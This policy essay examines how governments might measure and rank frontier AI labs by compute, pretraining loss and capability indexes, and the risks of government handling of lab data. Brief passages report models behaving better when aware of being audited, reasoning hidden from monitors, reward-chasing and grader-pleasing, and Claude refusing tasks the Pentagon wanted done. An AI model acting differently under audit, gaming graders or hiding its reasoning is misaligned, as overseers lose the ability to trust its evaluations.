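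The state laws in California and New York do not cover a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, however capable it is. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish said that because of this threshold, the rules had already failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors and considers that reasonable.

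A legislature that lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would have to lower it again fairly soon, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that they become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this December would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next December, and 10^25 after 15 months. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 made training roughly three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the tenfold fall would take about 25 months.

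Training runs that need fewer operations also need fewer chips. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, a lab needs about 32,500 H100s to do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but only about 3,250 to do 10^25. The smaller number is about 0.2% of OpenAI's estimated fleet. Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public, assumes that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. A cluster of 3,250 chips would be much easier to hide from treaty inspectors, which worries backslashN. Nesov replied that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 after a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

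Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A lab may run thousands of experiments to find a method that greatly reduces the compute needed for its final training run. Rivals that learn the method can skip much of that experimentation. Officials who want to know which lab will lead next year would therefore learn much more from how much compute each lab has for research than from the size of its largest training run.

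### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different common measure, pretraining loss, and published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Labs normally keep these numbers secret.

To measure loss, a lab gives the model text that it kept out of the training data and records the probability p that the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. Over n tokens:

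loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 means it typically gave 47%.

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, but researchers have tracked loss through every generation of language model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki links lower losses to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. After OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, its models started solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and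 other measurements, that no lab will cross until it can better understand and monitor its models.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool, particularly for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it can rank finished models in the wrong order. The table gives his figures, as 机器之心 reports them. Lower loss and higher scores on AECI, Anthropic's index, are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
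|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If governments had set a limit at a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning accounts for much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o. The last two rows show a smaller, more recent example, in which Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

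Pachocki had already conceded this. He lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of perplexity, and notes that reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity. But he also believes that later training only brings out what a model can already do. If so, GPT-4.5's loss was a fair measure of its potential, and OpenAI had done less to bring it out.

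That defence works only if further progress still requires better pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that today's pretrained models are already good enough, and that later training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. A lab that did this could pull far ahead of its rivals with no change in its reported loss.

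Comparing losses between labs is harder still. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a lower loss (0.313) than GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761), but nobody thinks it is the better model. Anthropic and OpenAI measured the losses on different text. OpenAI used its own private code, partly because its researchers rely on that test most.

Labs also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte passage equally well. One lab divides it into 1,000 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token, while the other divides it into 800 longer tokens and reports 1.00. The total loss is 800 in both cases. Dividing this by the number of bytes, and by ln 2 to convert it into bits, gives both labs 0.29 bits per byte.

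Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. OpenAI let it use the private test set, on which Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819. Officials can compare this figure with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, placed the model in the same range as the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called the comparison a special case and suggested bits per byte and new test sets for wider use. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily. But Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

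A sudden change in loss is also hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no break then. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers offer the hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use long answers, a skill that raises benchmark scores but doesn't improve prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the pattern comes from how OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A government with only the loss figures might conclude that OpenAI was about to pull far ahead of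 other labs.

A legal limit would give labs a reason to make their losses look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice this, but a lab could instead change how it ends pretraining or mix in a different training objective, and the loss it reported would still be accurate. Kaplan argues that this would cost a lab almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. A lab could lower its score on a capabilities index only by making its product worse or lying.

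Kaplan and Pachocki also disagree about what a low loss implies for safety. Kaplan reports automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being audited. Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as loss falls, and Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A government therefore cannot tell from a lab's low loss whether its models are safer or more dangerous.

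### Capabilities indexes

A capabilities index has the advantage of measuring the finished model. Both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's version use item response theory, a method that test designers also use to compare students who sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so analysts can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has taken. In a simple version:

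expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Models two, four and six units above that should score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The first two-unit gain adds 38 percentage points and the last adds less than 2, so an index must keep adding harder benchmarks to distinguish the strongest models.

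AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a government could not directly compare an AECI score from Anthropic with an ECI score from Google.

On AECI, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) converts such gaps into time using a trend of 29 points a year at Anthropic, and at that rate three points is about five weeks. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available form. If both labs' models were tested the same way, the gap might shrink or even reverse.

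Unreleased models change the answer more. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, putting it 6.9 points, or about 12 weeks, ahead of Fable 5.2 and about four months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also has an unreleased model stronger than Astra, with a loss of 0.732, but Anthropic has no index score for it. Even if Anthropic were completely honest, an official could not tell whether its real lead was four months or nothing.

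The ranking also depends on how much compute each model is allowed to use to answer. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at the next setting down. In most of OpenAI's own charts, its models reach a given score at a much lower price. One lab may have the best model for a single very hard problem while another can afford to run more copies of a model that is almost as good. The cheaper model might well be more useful for automating research.

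A single score also hides a model's particular strengths. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on AECI, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet scores 132.9. But Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding and saw this as a disaster. If coding is what speeds up research, officials relying on the general index would have picked the wrong model.

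### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection to benchmark scores in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Testers have to grade thousands of answers, so they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam argues that this leads them to choose tidy tasks and leave out the messiness of real work, even in computer science.

Naam mainly criticizes METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Naam compares extrapolations of this measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the tasks models succeed at in real work are far shorter than the extrapolations suggest. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than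 METR's trend or the forecast *AI 2027* would imply. He concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) partly supports both sides. The check allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's growth rate is therefore more robust than its absolute numbers. This doesn't answer Naam, because reanalysing the same tidy tasks cannot show how models do on messy ones.

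There are other reasons to be careful with his comparison. Staff may give a better model harder jobs, which would keep its measured success down. Five months is also a short period from which to infer a trend. And research may speed up a great deal even if AI handles only the tidy parts, since those include coding and running experiments.

Bias in test scores changes the ranking of labs only if it differs between them. If every lab's models did half as well at work as on tests, the order would stay the same. Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the bias can differ. He describes the model as very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants, and reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Two models could therefore tie on an index and differ a lot in what a research team gets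 done with them.

Data on real work could correct for this, but Naam uses little or none from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Governments could ask each lab for the same data on a random sample of its real internal jobs: what share its models finish without help, and how long the jobs would have taken a person.

### How far behind the open models are

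The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese labs. Anyone can download and test them, yet estimates of how far they trail the closed American models vary by a factor of more than two. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it put the model three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI tested V4 Pro and estimated a gap of about eight months.

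DeepSeek had a commercial reason to choose a flattering comparison, but both figures could be accurate. A model can be close behind in mathematics and well behind in hacking, so the measured gap depends on which tests the evaluator picks and how it weights them. The gap also depends on which model the evaluator uses for comparison. Assuming progress of 29 points a year, a lab six months behind Fable 5.2 would be almost nine months behind Anthropic's best internal model.

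ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China as a whole is about six to seven months behind the United States. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow closely behind American ones. Following lets them train on the answers of American models, use efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, and buy similar training tasks more cheaply. The shorter gap estimates when China will have a model as good as today's best American one, while the longer gap is a better guide to what China could do alone.

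The difference between the gap in released models and the real gap matters when a government considers slowing its own labs. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. An official who compared only released models would see the gap shrink at first and might panic for no reason.

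Even a precise number may not settle the policy. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many of them discount benchmarks showing China behind because they fear China has a hidden advantage that the tests miss.

### What the three measures leave out

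The table compares the three measures with the parts of strategic position. It also includes the security of a model's weights, because theft can quickly end a lab's lead.

| What officials want to know | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the best model | Weak guide | Good for the pretrained model, poor for the finished one | Best of the three, if the lab includes unreleased models |
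| Lead over rivals | Misleading if one lab is more efficient | Usable only on the same test text and in the same unit | Usable if both labs' tests and settings match |
| Compute available for research | No | No | No |
| Speed of research | No | Partly, from the trend over several models | Partly, from the trend over several models |
| Security of the weights | No | No | No |

Labs should report compute for research as a separate figure, but officials should not assume that a lab with twice as much is twice as strong. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If every tenfold increase in compute raised capability by one equal step, a lab that gave up half its compute would lose only about 30% of a step. Comparing compute is more useful when the difference is large, such as when a rival has a tenth as many chips.

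Index scores reflect the speed of research only after the models exist, and they don't show why it changed. The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He asks whether Anthropic simply got the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's help with research, which could compound and widen Anthropic's lead. If the gain was instead a one-time effect of reinforcement learning, the lead should grow much less. The scores fit either explanation, so officials would need evidence about how the lab does its research.

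Security is the easiest of these to overlook. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model partly to protect it better. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own. The delay makes Anthropic look slower by every measure in the table. But if a lab is four months ahead and a rival steals its weights, it loses its lead in models. It would keep its advantages in chips and staff, and the rival would still need enough computing power to run the model at scale.

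### Which figures to ask for, and how long they last

Kaplan suggests that labs keep loss as an early warning and add an index score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how closely people remain involved. This combination is a good basis for judging risk. To rank the labs, a government would also need each lab's research compute, an assessment of its security, and all of this information from every leading lab for the same date.

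How each figure is defined matters as much as which figures governments request. An index score should cover the lab's best model, released or not, using the same tests and cost limit for every lab. Loss should be in bits per byte on a shared set of text that no lab has trained on. With both figures, officials could distinguish a lab that has a strong new pretrained model and has barely begun reinforcement learning from one that has already made most of the gains it can from an old model. The first lab may score lower today but have better prospects.

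These figures go out of date at different speeds. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The ECI covers only released models, so the lead among internal models may change at a different rate. But an official who gets scores every three months should expect the leader to change before the next set arrives.

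Loss can give somewhat more warning. In August, Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. An official who knew this could have expected a model of about that strength, but could not have predicted its score after reinforcement learning.

Compute totals stay accurate for longer, because a lab cannot install hundreds of thousands of chips in a few weeks. But if OpenAI's fleet is still quadrupling every year, a six-month-old figure is only half the current total. The labs' ranking by compute changes more slowly than the totals, except when a lab suddenly rents a whole data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

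A quarterly report would therefore be frequent enough to track compute and security, but not to rank models. To rank models, governments would need each lab to report whenever it finished a model clearly better than its last one. ARI's proposal to require an extra filing within four business days of a major change would be fast enough if the law counted a new internal model as a major change and the lab's rivals had to file too.

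## Whether governments can hold this information and use it well

Some people think governments shouldn't compile a file of everything they need to rank the labs, because it would also be useful to a foreign spy, a rival lab or an official with a grudge. Others believe confidentiality rules, courts and limits on who can read the file would make it safe enough. US officials learned a lot about unreleased models in 2026, and what they did with it is the best available test of these arguments.

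### Spies and trade secrets

A spy now has to break into each lab separately, but a central government file would reveal every lab's position in one breach. Hackers have stolen sensitive data from the US government before. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

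The damage would depend on what the file contained. Chip totals and test scores would help a foreign government choose which lab to attack, but they wouldn't show it how to build a model. IFP considers the secrecy concerns "manageable" even for much of the information it wants labs to publish, because leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical figures already. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. Some figures could reveal such breakthroughs. If a lab reported that a new method had cut its training costs by two thirds, a rival who saw the number would know that the method existed and was worth looking for. Governments could leave details like these at the lab and send examiners to read them there.

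Companies could also object in court. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak, although courts usually accept compulsory disclosure of plain facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring labs to report chip counts would be easier to defend than one requiring them to report how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe, which is partly a matter of opinion. Keeping the reports confidential might not protect a rule from this objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to compulsory reports on risks to children, even though companies would have given them only to the state.

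A promise of confidentiality gives trade secrets better protection. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation if it reveals trade secrets that the company submitted under such a promise. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can also go to prison.

### What knowledge of a lead might set off

Accurate information could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to develop powerful AI first. In the model, the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety. American officials might react the same way if they learned that a Chinese lab was two months behind instead of seven.

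But ignorance can also speed up a race. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US hurried to catch up. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few. Secrecy also helps in Armstrong's model, since a regulator that keeps every lab's position to itself doesn't change what the labs know about each other.

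Publishing only an industry total is another partial remedy. Epoch AI's estimates for five American labs at the end of 2025 add up to 6.15 million H100-equivalents. If a government published an exact total, OpenAI could subtract its own chips and learn that the other four had about 4.41 million between them, but not how many each had. If the total covered only two labs, each could work out the other's figure. Officials would still need the separate figures to judge which lab was ahead.

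### Approving a launch

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and what the models could do. The government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI started that limited launch on 26 June 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to give everyone access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

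The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had little real choice. OpenAI had just seen what might happen to a lab that the government considered a problem. The June executive order had ruled out compulsory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The restrictions ended a few weeks later, after the company and the administration agreed on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

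The Center, a left-leaning think tank, worries most about favouritism. Because the standards are secret, officials could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. The Center does not document a case of this happening. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to require officials to disclose such decisions and to let companies challenge them in court, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override them.

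Lawsuits may be too slow to remedy short delays. GPT-5.6 was delayed by 12 days, about a quarter of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company could win in court long after the delay had made it lose the lead. A rule requiring officials to give written reasons within two or three days would probably restrain them more than lawsuits would, and a court could still review those reasons later.

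### CAISI stops publishing

In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models but still wasn't publishing its assessments in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department had already deleted details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of announcing them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

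Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But CAISI could have kept publishing overall results. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outsiders an independent estimate of eight months to compare with DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six. Without such reports, the public can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

US officials have also reportedly asked labs to let American agencies test new models before the UK AISI does. They have good reason to want early warning of a model that could attack American networks. However, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. If a lab sets aside 30 days for testing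 before a release and US agencies take the first 20, the larger British team has 10 left.

### A supplier, a critic and an opponent in court

Anthropic has sold AI to the US government, criticised its policies and sued it, so its dispute with the Pentagon is evidence of whether a lab can safely be candid. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

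The government argues that it can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful military operations its product will support. A model might refuse a task or shut down during an operation. Pentagon staff also can't inspect a model as they would hardware, because models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Justice Department lawyers quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, sides with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the Pentagon relies on.

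In August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations. She found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the memo relied on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after the military had installed them, which the government later abandoned. The only remaining justification was the government's loss of trust in the company. As evidence for that, officials had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin concluded that they had wanted to make an example of a critic. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose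 another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in September. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. The law did not require officials to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The majority agreed that the company's public statements were protected speech, but found that the failed negotiations, not the statements, had led to the designation.

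The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court gave weight to Anthropic's doubts about the government's "AI-first" strategy and to tasks that Claude had refused, even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

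Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but a lab's lawyers could base opposite advice on them. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned similar rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

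Neither court considered a compulsory report, and the dispute began over contract terms, so this is only indirect evidence about reporting. Still, a lab's frank statements about its products can be used against it. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models. If a lab told CAISI that its new model sometimes ignored instructions, military buyers who read the report could use it to exclude the lab, and a competitor that didn't disclose the same fault would look safer.

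The dispute hasn't stopped Anthropic from sharing information. It continued to discuss Mythos with the government, and in December it and OpenAI told US officials about the weaknesses in cryptography before announcing them. Other labs might be more cautious, and the law could reassure them by limiting how officials use safety reports. NASA has long run a similar system for aviation, in which pilots report near misses in confidence and the aviation regulator generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. There are too few AI labs for their reports to be anonymous, but a law could keep those reports out of purchasing decisions and contract lawsuits.

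### CAISI's money and legal standing

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News puts the budget of Britain's AISI at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is $80 to 90 million, so the $84 million a year that IFP proposes for CAISI would roughly match it.

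IFP's plan for 184 staff works out to about $457,000 per person, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for 22 people. Placing six people in each of five labs would take 30 staff, and quarterly assessments like METR's would take another 12. Those 42 people would cost about $19 million, nearly all of the $20 million a year in a bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June.

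Representative Obernolte, who sponsored that bill, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but House rules kept the committee from authorising more than $20 million. The America First Policy Institute, despite backing the Pentagon against Anthropic, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agrees that CAISI needs more money, partly because people who can test frontier models can easily earn more at a company. But most agencies are running at roughly 2026 funding levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and the bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

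The bill would also write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for an administration to sideline or abolish. No statute currently sets out its duties, and neither the labs nor other agencies have to act on its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the June export controls, but that its results had little influence on the decision. In April the White House removed CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job, which some officials attributed to the feud with the company. His successor resigned after a few months, and CAISI has had no permanent director since.

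Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that these systems worked less well if any one of the oversight body's capacity, the requirements, the compliance checks or the enforcement was weak. The US has good testers, but too few of them. It has no federal duty to report compute or capabilities, and officials have improvised enforcement with tools such as export controls. More money would help with capacity and checks, but Congress would have to supply the requirements and enforcement.

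### Who in government sees the data

A lab that gives information to CAISI can't be sure who else will read it. The Trump administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in October it was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report there to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Some people argue that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money, according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Critics fear that officials will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry.

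Security agencies now have a larger part in testing, so they should depend less on what the labs tell them. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former official who said that past reviews had involved a lot of "hand holding" and "self-explanation" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to test models on their own. The National Security Agency is also used to keeping secrets, but it is part of the Defense Department, which is fighting Anthropic in court.

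IFP would make CAISI the government's centre for AI expertise and have it send other agencies the analysis they need, such as analysis of biological risks for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of financial risks for the Treasury. A small team could then hold the labs' original figures. Cabinet officials deciding whether to intervene would receive an estimate of the gap between labs, with its range, and military buyers would receive no information from the safety reports. A log of who opened each file would help courts and Congress enforce those limits.

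### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A lab's incentives in reporting depend on how the recipient will use the information. An investor or a military buyer may reward a lab for being ahead, while a regulator may delay its next model. When the June order came out, AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might change their release plans if they feared security officials would slow them down. No lab is known to have hidden a capability for this reason, but the money at stake could be considerable.

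Suppose a lab earns $185 million a day, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and a new model would raise that by 10%. Each day of delay would cost the lab $18.5 million in revenue, so a 12-day hold like the one on GPT-5.6 would cost $222 million. If exaggerating the model's abilities would raise the lab's chance of winning a $200 million contract by ten percentage points, the lie would be worth $20 million on average. A lab that had to give both officials the same figure would therefore have far more reason to understate the model's abilities than to exaggerate them.

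A lab's shareholders can gain when it exaggerates its lead. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and was worth almost $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If an exaggerated lead raised the value of a company that size by 0.1%, its shareholders would be about $2 billion richer on paper, though they could sue once the truth came out.

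| What the reader will use the report for | Likely pressure on the lab | Figures to treat with most care |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI for the government | Exaggerate | Test scores and reliability |
| Investing in the lab | Exaggerate | Lead over rivals and speed of research |
| Deciding whether to delay a release | Play down | Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking |
| Enforcing a cap on capabilities research | Play down or relabel | How the lab divides its compute |
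| Deciding whether to loosen rules to stay ahead of China | Exaggerate the threat | Chinese labs' progress |
| Forecasting, with no effect on the lab | Little, but also little reason to take care | Anything that takes effort to measure |

Officials can use these opposing pressures by comparing what a lab tells different audiences. If a lab told investors it was six months ahead but told a regulator its best model was ordinary, it would need to explain at least one of those statements. Regular reporting dates, such as the first of every month, would also help by giving labs less chance to tailor their figures to a decision they know is coming.

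Labs would have little reason to distort their reports if governments promised never to act on them, but officials would then have to ignore a warning about a dangerous model. A narrower promise would be easier to keep. The law could list the dangers that justify delaying a model, require officials to give their reasons to the lab and to a court, and forbid them to use the report for anything else. Labs would still have a reason to play down those dangers, so officials should test for them directly.
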